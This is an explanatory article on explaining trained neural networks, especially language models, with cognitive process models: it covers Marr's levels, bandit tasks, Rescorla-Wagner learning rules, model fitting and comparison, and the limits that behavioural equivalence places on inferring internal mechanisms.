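# Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Cognitive Process Models

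## What a cognitive process model is and how one is fitted to a network

A cognitive process model is an explicit, step-by-step account of how a system turns inputs into outputs, with few enough parts for a person to follow. Psychologists write such models, usually as a handful of equations or a short program, to explain how people remember, judge and choose. They test a model by comparing its predictions with people's actual behaviour. Since about 2017, researchers have applied the same method to artificial neural networks, and lately mostly to large language models. These are the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Researchers hope to explain a network's behaviour in terms a person can understand, without having to examine its internal workings.

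The word "model" can be confusing because it refers to both the language model, which is the network being explained, and the process model, which explains it.

### Why a fully known network can still be opaque

A trained network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. A language model turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, repeatedly combines them with its weights (the values set in training), and produces a probability for each possible next word. Anyone who has the weights can repeat every step. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that people know the hardware, the program and the training objective, yet still fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge. In their view, this is because an automatic procedure tuned billions of parameters on huge datasets, which makes it hard to work out what any one parameter is for, let alone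 what procedure the parameters carry out together. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use "black box" for any network whose operations a practitioner cannot interpret simply by inspecting it, so the term covers networks that are not secret and, on their view, all but the very simplest ones.

"Very simplest" may now be too strict a limit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues printed out the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no tools, which game it was for. Astra named Breakout, with 99% confidence. Follow-up work came within weeks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude, which could read structure it recognised but fell back on prior expectations when asked what data the network was trained on. *Can an LLM Actually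 Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) checked such readings against the actual weights and found that some of the recovered structure was real, but found no evidence that the skill extends to tracing an arbitrary network. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) also notes that Astra read only small networks from raw weights alone, and that its edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model used in much of the early work described below, has 175 billion weights, about ten million times as many as the Breakout player.

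Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that many leading developers release neither weights nor training data, so behaviour is often the only evidence outsiders can gather. They can still gather more of it than psychologists had to work with for decades. A researcher can send thousands of prompts through a public interface, record the replies, and start each session with a network that carries nothing over from the previous one.

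### What makes an account a process model

Suppose a language model plays two slot machines. The prompt lists the model's past winnings, and the model names a machine for the next pull. Researchers can study this behavior in several ways, which yield different kinds of information.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a benchmark as a standardised test in which every question has one correct response. Here it might measure the share of pulls that went to the better machine. Two networks could reach the same share with different strategies, one by tracking average winnings and the other by staying with whatever paid last, and the score would not distinguish them. Feature attribution methods identify which parts of an input mattered for an output. They might show that the two most recent payouts influenced a choice, but not how the network combined them. A circuit is a set of components inside the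 network that together carry out some operation. Researchers usually establish one through internal interventions, changing the network's internal activity and observing the effect on its output, so they need the weights. A process model of the same play would be a rule that keeps a running value for each machine, updates it after each payout, and turns the values into a probability of choosing each machine. The rule makes predictions for any sequence of wins and losses, including sequences that are new to the network, and a researcher can check them without looking inside the network.

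Psychologists often disagree about which models count as process models. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, asked 62 researchers to classify 116 well-known models, and agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0.60 is the benchmark for good. They propose five requirements for a process model. The most important is an intermediate stage, a quantity between input and output that depends on the input, helps produce the output, and represents a state of the system. A running estimate of a slot machine's value is one example. By their analysis, prospect theory, the famous account of how people weigh gambles, has no such stage. It values a gamble by multiplying subjective payoffs by subjective probabilities, but doesn't specify the steps the mind takes to do this or their order.

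A process model also needs a stated scope, so that a reader knows which parts of it represent something in the system and which are there only to make the calculation work. Its intermediate stage must yield testable predictions of its own. Jarecki and colleagues give the example of the priority heuristic, a rule in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time and stop at the first big enough difference. Studies supported its predictions about choices, but its predictions about how people search for information failed. The intermediate values must also come from the input, not be inferred from the output. This excludes models whose only internal quantities are fitted weights, which Jarecki and colleagues call measurement models. One example is a regression that estimates how strongly each piece of information affects a choice. Such a regression is useful, but it is closer to a summary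 of the behaviour than to an account of how the behaviour is produced.

Their remaining requirement, compatibility, means something different for a network. For people, it means that the proposed steps should fit what psychologists know about memory and attention. A language model has different constraints. Its input includes the whole list of past payouts at every turn, so it could weight them all in one pass without keeping a running value. It might be impossible to tell from the choices alone which method the model used.

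Ma and Peters (2020) report in *A neural network walks into a lab* that cognitive process models typically have fewer than twenty free parameters, while the deep networks of the time had roughly a thousand to a billion parameters. A free parameter is a number in the model, such as a learning rate, whose value the researcher estimates from behaviour. The process model is meant to have few enough parts to read, so it leaves out almost everything about the network except the part that governs the behaviour being studied.

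### Marr's levels

The usual way to classify this kind of explanation comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In 1982 Marr proposed three questions about any information-processing system: what problem it solves, which algorithm and representations it uses, and what physical parts it runs on. One of his examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Addition fits the task because a customer's total must not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up, and addition gives the same total in any order. The register may represent prices in decimal or binary and add them digit by digit with a carry, and it may be built from gears or transistors. Someone can know that the machine adds without knowing how, or know every gear in it without realizing that it adds.

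Process models belong to the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. Rational analysis, a related method, starts from the top level and predicts behaviour by working out the best solution to the system's problem under its constraints. Circuits and individual artificial neurons belong to the physical level. As Davies and Khakzar warn, one can fill in the algorithmic level trivially for a trained network by calling its internal vectors the representations and its sequence of matrix multiplications the algorithm, which is true but explains nothing.

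Marr's levels are a loose guide to what counts as a process model. Of the 38 researchers in Jarecki and colleagues' survey who knew the levels, 20 leaned towards thinking that the algorithmic level makes clear what a process model is, and 16 leaned the other way. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the distinction between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation of a network may include elements of both.

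### How the method reached language models

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued for using psychology to interpret neural networks. They knew of only two earlier machine learning papers that had used behavioural experiments this way. Their method depends little on a network's internals. A researcher proposes a property the network may rely on, one that people can judge by eye even if no program can compute it. The researcher then works out how the network should respond to chosen inputs if it does rely on that property, builds those inputs and checks how the network responds. Ritter and colleagues borrowed a test from research on how children learn words and found that image classifiers, like children, tend to group objects by shape rather than colour.

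Language models made the approach much easier because researchers can type the experiment in as text. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a set of classic experiments through OpenAI's public interface. They analysed its answers much as psychologists analyse those of human subjects, including by fitting regressions to its choices. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2023, and many later studies follow its format.

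Ku and colleagues then organised these scattered studies into a research programme, sorting the available methods by Marr's levels. The computational level covers predictions from the training objective (a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string of words) and tests of whether a network's probability judgements obey the laws of probability. The algorithmic level covers methods from cognitive psychology, such as studying patterns of error, similarity judgements and word associations, and the implementation level covers methods modelled on neuroscience. They also argue that the ideal solution is worth studying even when a network only approximates it, because departures from the ideal show where an algorithmic explanation is needed. Ma and Peters were concerned with a different aim, using networks to model people.

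### Designing the task and recording the choices

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is in effect a manual for fitting process models to human choices, and most of it applies unchanged to networks. It begins with the experiment, before any equations, because statistics cannot distinguish two candidate processes that would behave alike in the task.

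The two-step task, which Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3, is an example of a design that can distinguish between two candidate processes. The player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet with probability 0.7 and otherwise to the other ship's planet. An alien on the planet it reaches gives the player treasure or junk. If a ship lands on the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there, a learner that just repeats whatever preceded a reward will take the same ship again, whereas a learner that knows where the ships usually go will switch, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet. The two processes therefore predict opposite changes in the share of trials on which the player repeats its last choice, which is easy to count. GPT-3's choices followed the second pattern. Wilson and Collins want a signature like this to be visible in simple counts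 before anyone fits a model, because in their experience modelling rarely finds an effect that simpler analysis gives no hint of.

One problem specific to language models is that the experiment may have been in their training data. Binz and Schulz first gave GPT-3 twelve well-known verbal puzzles, and each of its answers was one a person might have given. But GPT-3 had quite possibly been trained on these puzzles or similar texts, and small changes to the puzzles worsened its performance. In a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, reordering the cards was enough to change its answer from the correct pair to a wrong one. They therefore switched to tasks in which a program generates each trial afresh.

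*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) describes such a task, built for an early version of Claude. The prompt describes four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine pays half a dollar with a fixed probability of 0.25 or 0.75, which the prompt does not reveal, and otherwise pays nothing. The network visits each casino 24 times, making 96 choices. After every choice, the program adds the result to a list of past payouts in the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the network. The weights never change, so any improvement is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from material in the prompt. The prompt labels the machines with random letters (never U or I, which carry meanings) and varies their order, so that a preference for a letter or position is not mistaken for learning.

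Several settings affect how a network's recorded choices should be interpreted. Binz and Schulz, and later Schubert and colleagues, set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the network give its top answer every time. Some interfaces also report the probability of each answer, and Binz and Schulz used those probabilities directly in one analysis. A process model fitted to choices made with a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning written out before the answer, may not describe choices made without one. Ku and colleagues cite work in which language models chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally with such reasoning but noisily without it, sometimes ignoring the gambles' probabilities altogether.

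### Writing down the candidates

The workhorse for tasks like this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from a 1972 theory of learning. It keeps a value $V(a)$ for each option $a$. After option $a$ pays out $r_t$ on trial $t$, the rule moves the value part of the way towards the payout:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t - V_t(a)$$

The difference $\delta_t$ is the prediction error, or surprise. The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the value moves toward the latest payout. The value never changes if $\alpha$ is 0 and becomes equal to the latest payout if $\alpha$ is 1.

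A variant has separate rates for good and bad surprises:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}\,\delta_t & \text{if } \delta_t > 0 \\ \alpha^{-}\,\delta_t & \text{if } \delta_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha^{+}$ is the larger, good news counts for more than bad news. With the two rates equal this is the original rule again.

Values are not yet choices. The softmax rule turns them into probabilities:

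$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V_t(a)}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta V_t(k)}}$$

Here $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the highest-valued option gets nearly all the probability. This parameter is separate from the language model's sampling temperature. A network at sampling temperature zero has no randomness, but a fit to its choices can still give a modest $\beta$, because the fitted value also reflects influences that the process model leaves out, such as a label or the order of the list.

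Wilson and Collins insist that rival models must have a real chance of explaining the behaviour. For a two-machine task, they compare a player that presses buttons at random, one that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, the Rescorla-Wagner learner, a "choice kernel" that repeats its recent choices regardless of reward, and a mixture of the last two. The choice kernel is a serious rival for language models, since Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 tended to pick whichever option it had already seen more often. They suspected this came from its training on text, where a phrase that has just occurred is likely to occur again. Habits of this kind belong in the model even when they are not what is being studied. In a simulation where players had a bias towards one side, Wilson and Collins recovered learning rates far more accurately when the fitted model included a term for that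 bias.

### A worked example: two payouts and one choice

Suppose a network chooses between two machines that each pay half a dollar or nothing. Each machine's value starts at 0.25, the average of the two payouts, following Schubert and colleagues. The network plays machine A twice, getting 0.5 and then 0, and has not yet played machine B. We can compare two models of the network, both with $\beta = 10$: one has a single learning rate of 0.5, and the other has a rate of 0.9 for payouts above the machine's current value and 0.1 for payouts below it.

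With the single rate, the first payout is 0.25 better than expected, so A rises by half of that, to 0.375. The second payout is zero, which is 0.375 worse than expected, so A falls by half of that, to 0.1875. With separate rates, the win raises A almost all the way to the payout, to 0.475, and the loss barely lowers it.

| | One rate (0.5) | Two rates (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
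| After a payout of 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| After a payout of 0 | 0.1875 | 0.4275 |
| Value of B throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of choosing A next | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The last row comes from the softmax rule. With two options, the probability of choosing A depends only on A's value minus the other option's value, which is −0.0625 in one case and 0.1775 in the other. Multiplied by 10, these differences give probabilities of $1/(1+e^{0.625}) \approx 0.35$ and $1/(1+e^{-1.775}) \approx 0.86$.

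The two-rate model gives a probability of 0.86 that the network will choose A, and the one-rate model gives 0.35. If the network chooses A, the choice therefore favours two rates by a factor of about 2.5. If it chooses B, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.65, and the choice favours the single rate by a factor of about 4.5. The probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed outputs is its likelihood. For a run of choices, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, each computed from the payouts up to that point. Researchers add logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Each choice of A raises the two-rate model's log-likelihood by 0.90 relative to the one-rate model's, and each choice of B lowers it by 1.50.

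A single choice provides very little evidence for one process model over another, but differences in how well the models predict each choice add up over a session. Their total is the usual measure of behavioural fit, which is how well a process model predicts the network's recorded outputs.

### Estimating the parameters

The example took the learning rates and $\beta$ as given. In practice they are unknown, so the researcher searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. With two parameters, a computer can try every point on a grid. With more, it starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the values to increase the likelihood. This search can stop at a local maximum, so Wilson and Collins recommend running it from many random starting points and keeping the best result.

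The amount of data matters because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. In the example, after the first payout only, the gap between the machines is $0.25\alpha$, so the choice probability depends on the product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A learning rate of 0.5 with $\beta = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.25 with $\beta = 20$ both give A a probability of 0.78, so no choice at that point could distinguish them. After the second payout, the probabilities differ, at 0.35 and 0.42. Identifiability is the question of whether the available data single out one set of parameter values, or one model, and longer and more varied sequences help them do so.

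Short records can also make parameter estimates grow without limit. If the network's choice of A after two payouts were the only one on record, the two-rate fit would keep increasing $\beta$, because each increase makes the model assign that choice a higher probability. Schubert and colleagues limited such estimates with priors. A prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before the data are considered, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. They chose the parameter values with the highest posterior. Their prior on learning rates was nearly flat, so it mostly affected estimates at the extremes. They fitted each run of 96 choices separately, which shows how much the estimates vary from run to run.

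### Comparing models

The two-rate model contains the one-rate model as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse. More generally, extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly but explains nothing because each parameter only records what the subject did.

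Model comparison therefore needs either a test on unseen data or a penalty for complexity. With people, fresh data can be hard to come by. With a network a researcher can often just generate more runs and see how well the fitted model predicts them, and it is a little surprising how much of this literature relies on penalties all the same. The common one is the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

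where $k$ is the number of free parameters, $N$ the number of choices and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood at the best-fitting values. Lower is better. Over 96 choices the "model" with one parameter per choice has a BIC of $96 \times \ln 96 \approx 438$. A coin flip, with no parameters, has $2 \times 96 \times \ln 2 \approx 133$, and wins easily.

For the slot machines, the single-rate model has two parameters ($\alpha$ and $\beta$) and the two-rate model has three. The additional parameter adds $\ln 96 \approx 4.56$ to the BIC. Because the BIC subtracts twice the log-likelihood, the two-rate model has the lower BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half of that, about 2.3. Just three choices like the choice of A above, each adding 0.90, would be enough if the other 93 made no net difference. Spread over the whole session, the required gain means raising the probability given to each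 choice by about 2.4% on average.

BIC scores also convert into approximate posterior probabilities if the candidate models are assumed to be equally likely at the start, with each model's probability proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}/2}$. With two candidates, a gap of 2 points gives the better one a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 6 gives it 0.95. Schubert and colleagues reported their comparisons in this form and found that a model with two learning rates beat a model with one. The probabilities sum to one across the models compared, so a model with a probability of 0.95 may still be a poor account of the network if all its rivals were worse.

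### Recovery tests

Before trusting an estimate, a researcher should check the fitting procedure with a recovery test. The researcher simulates data from a known model, runs the procedure on the data, and checks whether it recovers that model and its parameters.

Wilson and Collins did this for the Rescorla-Wagner model with two machines that paid out on 20% and 80% of pulls. They simulated 1,000 players with random learning rates and random values of $\beta$, each making 1,000 choices, and fitted the model to each player. The recovered values agreed fairly well with the true ones, especially when $\beta$ was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both $\beta$ and the learning rate were worse. This is because choices are almost random when $\beta$ is near zero, whatever the learning rate. When $\beta$ is very high, the player takes the better machine nearly every time, so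 raising it further changes almost nothing.

A recovery test is only informative about the design and the range of parameters it simulates, so these limits shouldn't be carried over to another experiment. Wilson and Collins's machines paid 1 or 0. The casino task halves the payouts, which halves all the values, so $\beta$ must be twice as large to produce the same choices. The casino task also has 96 choices per run, while theirs had 1,000.

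The same can be done for whole models. Wilson and Collins simulated their five kinds of player, fitted all five models to each simulated record, and counted how often BIC picked the true one. When the simulated choices were noisy, BIC always picked the random button-presser correctly, but it identified the four-parameter mixture of learning and habit only 30% of the time, presumably because noisy choices from a rich model look much like random ones and BIC then favours a model with fewer parameters. Yet when the mixture did win, it was the true model in 97% of cases, whereas the random player was the true model in only 54% of its wins. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart.

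Wilson and Collins stress that even a perfect score here is a best case, because the test guarantees that the true process is one of the candidates. With a real mind, the true process is almost certainly not among them, and there is no reason to expect it to be for a network with several hundred billion weights.

### Simulating the winner

A model can win the comparison and still fail to reproduce the interesting features of the network's behaviour. The remaining check is to simulate the winning model on the task, using its fitted parameters to generate its own choices, and to analyse those choices in the same way as the network's.

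Simulating a fitted model is a stricter test than computing its likelihood. In a likelihood calculation, the model predicts each choice from the network's real history, so its errors don't carry over to later trials. In simulation, each choice depends on the model's own earlier choices. Wilson and Collins describe a task in which the better of two machines becomes the worse one partway through, and a simulated learner that switched machines after the change. They fitted two models to its choices. A choice kernel, which ignores payouts, fitted better because the learner, like most learners, often repeated its choices. But in simulation the choice kernel never reverses, and reversal was the behavior the task was meant to study. A win-stay-lose-shift model fitted worse but did reverse. Wilson and Collins would discard the choice kernel, and they take its better fit as a warning that the win-stay-lose-shift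 model lacks something important.

A model can also fail by performing the task better than the learner it was fitted to. In another of their simulations, three pictures each call for a particular button, and a "blind" learner ignores the pictures and learns only which buttons are rewarded overall. They fitted its choices with a model that does use the pictures. This wrong model gave a higher average likelihood to the blind learner's choices than to those of learners that used the pictures, because the blind learner was less noisy. Simulating the model with the parameters fitted to the blind learner exposed the error, because the model mastered the task far better than the blind learner had.

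A model that passes also computes, for each trial in the recorded choices, a value for each machine and a surprise for each payout, neither of which appears in the transcript. Psychologists look for traces of such hidden quantities in brain scans and pupil dilation. In a network with open weights, researchers can look for them in the internal activity, where every number is available.

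## What input-output data can and cannot show about an internal process

The running value and the surprise that a fitted learning rule computes on each trial belong to the rule. Good predictions of a network's choices do not settle whether the network computes anything like them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule itself shows why. It updates a value after every payout, but anyone can expand those updates into a single formula. If a slot machine starts at value $V_1$ and pays out $r_1, \dots, r_n$ on its first $n$ pulls, then

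$$V_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)^n V_1 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{n-i}\, r_i$$

This is a weighted sum of all the payouts, in which older payouts count for less. With a learning rate of 0.5, a starting value of 0.25 and payouts of 0.5 and then 0, it gives 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, the same as the step-by-step calculation in the worked example above. The two versions agree for every possible sequence, so no record of choices can favour either. A recovery test can't tell them apart either, because both would simulate the same data. Yet the step-by-step version stores only one number per machine, while the weighted sum needs the full list of payouts.

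The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn named this distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), calling two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Someone can multiply 37 by 24 by adding up twenty-four 37s or by long multiplication and get 888 either way, but the two methods differ in how long they take and what errors they produce. Repeated addition takes longer as the second number grows, while long multiplication takes longer only as the numbers gain digits. Leaving out one addition gives 851, while forgetting to carry the 2 from 7 × 4 in long multiplication gives 868.

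### Machines that no outside experiment can tell apart

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and reading its display, without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each button press moves the machine to another state, and each state has a fixed output. Suppose a lamp lights whenever the number of presses so far is odd. The machine may have two states, odd and even, or it may have four, counting 0, 1, 2, 3 and then back to 0, with the lamp lit at 1 and 3. Both machines give the same output after any sequence of presses, so the experimenter cannot tell which one it is.

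Moore proved that among machines with identical behaviour there is just one with the fewest states, provided that every state can be reached from every other. That machine is a sensible default description, but an experimenter cannot conclude that it is the one in the box, which may well be the four-state counter.

Moore also showed that after any finite experiment, some machines that fit the results could still be told apart by a further experiment. For example, until someone dials its code, a combination lock behaves exactly like a lock that never opens. If the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, a long enough experiment can determine the machine's behaviour. This helps little with a language model, because the number of possible inputs is so large. GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows roughly $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts.

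### Trading representation against process

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as lists of abstract statements. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not settle this, because no one can test a representation without also assuming something about the processes that use it.

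The proof is short. A model encodes a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation ($E$), transforms it ($T$) and decodes the result into a response ($D$), so the response is $D(T(E(S)))$. Now take any other form of representation that preserves the same distinctions, and let $f$ translate from the old form into the new one and $f^{-1}$ translate back. Build a second model with the processes

$$E^{*} = fE, \qquad T^{*} = f\,T f^{-1}, \qquad D^{*} = D f^{-1}$$

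The second model's response is $D f^{-1} f\,T f^{-1} f E(S)$. Each $f^{-1}f$ cancels, which leaves $D(T(E(S)))$, the original model's response. The second model also passes through a matching series of internal states, so if each of its steps takes as long as the original's, it predicts the same response times.

In Anderson's example, people see a tilted R and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. A picture model represents the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it in small steps until it is upright, and then compares it with a stored upright R. A model made of statements lists the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles from an axis, and changes the recorded angle in small steps. Both models predict that people take longer when the letter is tilted further.

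Hayes-Roth replied at once in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), arguing that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions and listing five fallacies in the argument. Pylyshyn also objected, and Anderson answered both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Anderson had already conceded a good deal in the original paper. The general recipe requires the second model to translate back, transform and translate forward in the time the first model takes just to transform, so one has to assume that the second model works faster. Anderson defended this assumption only by noting that too little was known about the brain to rule it out. The proof also guarantees that a mimic exists, but not that it is simple. In the letter example the mimic is simple, but a list of angles could just as easily jump to upright in one step, and the only reason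 to rule this out is to match the picture model. Anderson answered that turning a picture slowly is an equally arbitrary assumption.

### One item at a time, or both at once

When people search a short memorized list, their response time grows roughly linearly with the list's length. Psychologists in the 1960s took this as a sign that people check the items one at a time. In the 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that a system checking all the items at once can produce the same times.

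Take two items, A and B. A serial system picks one at random, finishes it, and then does the other. Each item takes a random time at rate $v$, meaning that it has the same chance of finishing in every instant, however long it has been running, and takes $1/v$ on average. The probability density for A finishing first after a time $t_1$, with B following after a further time $t_2$, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot v e^{-v t_1}\cdot v e^{-v t_2} = \tfrac{v^2}{2}\, e^{-v(t_1+t_2)}$$

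A parallel system starts both items together, each at rate $v/2$, and gives the survivor the full rate $v$ once the other has finished. For A to finish first at $t_1$, A must finish at that moment and B must still be running:

$$\tfrac{v}{2}e^{-v t_1/2}\cdot e^{-v t_1/2}\cdot v e^{-v t_2} = \tfrac{v^2}{2}\, e^{-v(t_1+t_2)}$$

The case where B finishes first works the same way. The two systems therefore have the same joint distribution of finishing order and finishing times, so no amount of timing data from this task can distinguish them. With $v$ at 10 per second, both finish the first item after 0.1 seconds on average and the second after 0.2. Longer lists don't distinguish them either if the parallel system always divides a total rate of $v$ among the unfinished items. Both systems then take $n/v$ on average to finish $n$ items.

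Making one item harder makes it much less believable, though still possible, that a parallel system is mimicking a serial one. Suppose the serial system handles A at 20 per second and B at 5 per second. The average wait for the first finish is 0.05 seconds when A finishes first and 0.2 seconds when B does. A parallel system with constant rates cannot produce this difference, because its average wait for the first finish is the same whichever item wins. A parallel system can still match the serial one perfectly if its rates change before either item has finished, with A's falling from 10 per second towards zero and B's rising from 2.5 towards 5. But it is hard to see why anyone would propose such a system except to imitate the serial one.

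### Two networks with the same input-output law

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two small networks that compute the same function in different ways. One is recurrent, with four on-off units that each read the other three and switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units get this right 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1, waits for two updates, and reads unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

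In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all three of the other units. Because three is odd, the input still affects the output, while the starting state of every other unit arrives twice and cancels out. Only noise then weakens the signal. A unit's fidelity is twice its reliability minus one, so a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect unit scores 1. Multiplying the fidelities along the way gives 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155 for the recurrent network's four units and 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155 for the chain's two links. In both networks, the output therefore equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time from every starting state.

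He and colleagues compared the two networks on integrated information, a quantity from a disputed theory of consciousness that measures how much a system loses when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. The example does not depend on the theory, since it requires only a property of the mechanism that the outputs do not determine. Trials that record only the input and this output leave the log-likelihood ratio between the networks unchanged. Also recording a single interior unit after the first update adds about 0.18 to the ratio per trial on average, enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

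The two networks match only at this delay. The probability that the output is on can differ by 0.477 after one update and by 0.074 after three, even when the chain is read one unit earlier or later to match. An experimenter who could choose the delay could therefore tell the two networks apart from input-output data alone. But He and colleagues also prove that for every recurrent network of this kind, and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network has the same input-output law, though it may need more units. Their construction turns a recurrent network with four units and two updates into a feed-forward network with twelve units.

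The main theorems concern one-sided claims about a mechanism, such as "its integrated information exceeds 0.2 bits". They depend on $D$, the average log-likelihood per trial that the best mix of experiments provides against the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false. If $D$ is zero, a procedure that asserts the claim at most 5 per cent of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5 per cent of the time when it is true, whatever the sample size. If $D$ is positive, a procedure with the same error limit that is sure to eventually assert the true claim needs at least $\ln(20)/D$ trials on average, or about 30 when $D$ is 0.1.

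The theorems assume a finite set of possible experiments, each with finitely many outcomes, and every outcome must have a nonzero probability under every candidate mechanism. These probabilities must vary continuously with the mechanism's parameters, and the mechanism must stay the same from trial to trial. A language model answering a fixed prompt at sampling temperature zero breaks the condition on outcomes, because it gives one reply with certainty. Drawing prompts at random, as He and colleagues do when they test language models, restores the randomness. It is harder to specify the candidate mechanisms, which $D$ depends on, because no one has a list of them for a large language model. The theorems' trial counts therefore don't transfer to the process models fitted to chatbots. The result for $D = 0$ still holds without the theorems, because more outputs can't distinguish two accounts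 that give every output the same probability.

### What a good fit is worth

Even when rival accounts make different predictions, a good fit may be weak evidence. *How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues that a fit supports a theory only if the theory rules out plausible results and the data are precise enough to show that those results did not occur. For example, almost any learning rule predicts that a network will choose the better slot machine more and more often during a session, so observing this does not favor one rule over another. A choice after one win and one loss is more informative, because the one-rate and two-rate rules from the earlier example make different predictions there.

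Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers affirm the consequent in the reverse project, using networks to explain brains. The researchers reason that a model that works as people do will match human data, so a model that matches the data works as people do. The inference is just as invalid when the model is a learning rule and the data come from a network. Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two identical-looking mantelpiece clocks, one with clockwork inside and one with a microchip. Both show the right time, but you can't infer anything about one from knowing that the other needs winding.

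They also notice that researchers apply the argument in only one direction. When a network misclassifies an image that has been altered in ways people can't see, researchers usually adjust the network rather than conclude that it was the wrong kind of model.

The complaint is correct as a matter of deductive logic, but empirical science rarely proceeds by deduction. Guest and Martin themselves note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form and works only when there are good explanations to choose from. The complaint therefore applies most strongly to studies in which the fitted model outperformed only random guessing or another weak alternative.

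### What narrows the candidates

Researchers can make a great deal of progress despite the results on equivalence. Anderson pointed out that a model with many equivalents can still be refuted, and that refuting it refutes all of them. Psychologists also have several ways to narrow down the candidates, though some of these work differently for networks.

The largest loss is reaction time. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, puts every token through the same stack of layers, however hard the question. How long a reply takes depends on its length, the length of the prompt, the hardware and how busy the server is, so it can't be treated as a reaction time. A model that reasons in writing tends to write more on harder problems, so the number of tokens is a rough substitute, but it measures the written reasoning and not the computation behind each token.

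Errors are as useful for studying networks as they are for studying people, and they are more informative where an interface reports the probability of each answer, because a researcher can see how close the network came to making each mistake. But Anderson's construction reproduces errors too, so they only help researchers choose among accounts that someone would propose on other grounds.

Testing under new conditions carries over best to networks, because a researcher can replay a network's history with a single payout altered, which no one can do with a person. The two-rate rule from the earlier example uses a rate of 0.9 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. When machines pay only half a dollar or nothing, every win is a good surprise, so a network could get the same values by sorting payouts into wins and losses, without comparing them with a running value. If machine A, whose value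 is 0.475 after a win, then pays 0.30, this is a bad surprise under the two-rate rule, and the value falls only to 0.4575. A network that counts any payout above 0.25 as a win applies the large rate instead, and the value falls to 0.3175. With machine B still at 0.25 and $\beta$ at 10, the probability of choosing A next is 0.89 under the two-rate rule and 0.66 under the sorting rule, so a few dozen such trials would usually be enough to tell the two rules apart.

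People are unlikely to hold two dozen payouts in mind, so they have reason to keep a running value. This memory limit does not apply to GPT-3, whose prompt holds the whole list, but a limit on computation does. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if each update of a running value needs at least one layer, it cannot perform 200 updates one after another before it produces a token. If its choices still follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule after 200 payouts, with no written reasoning in between, its behaviour and number of layers together imply that it is doing something closer to the weighted sum.

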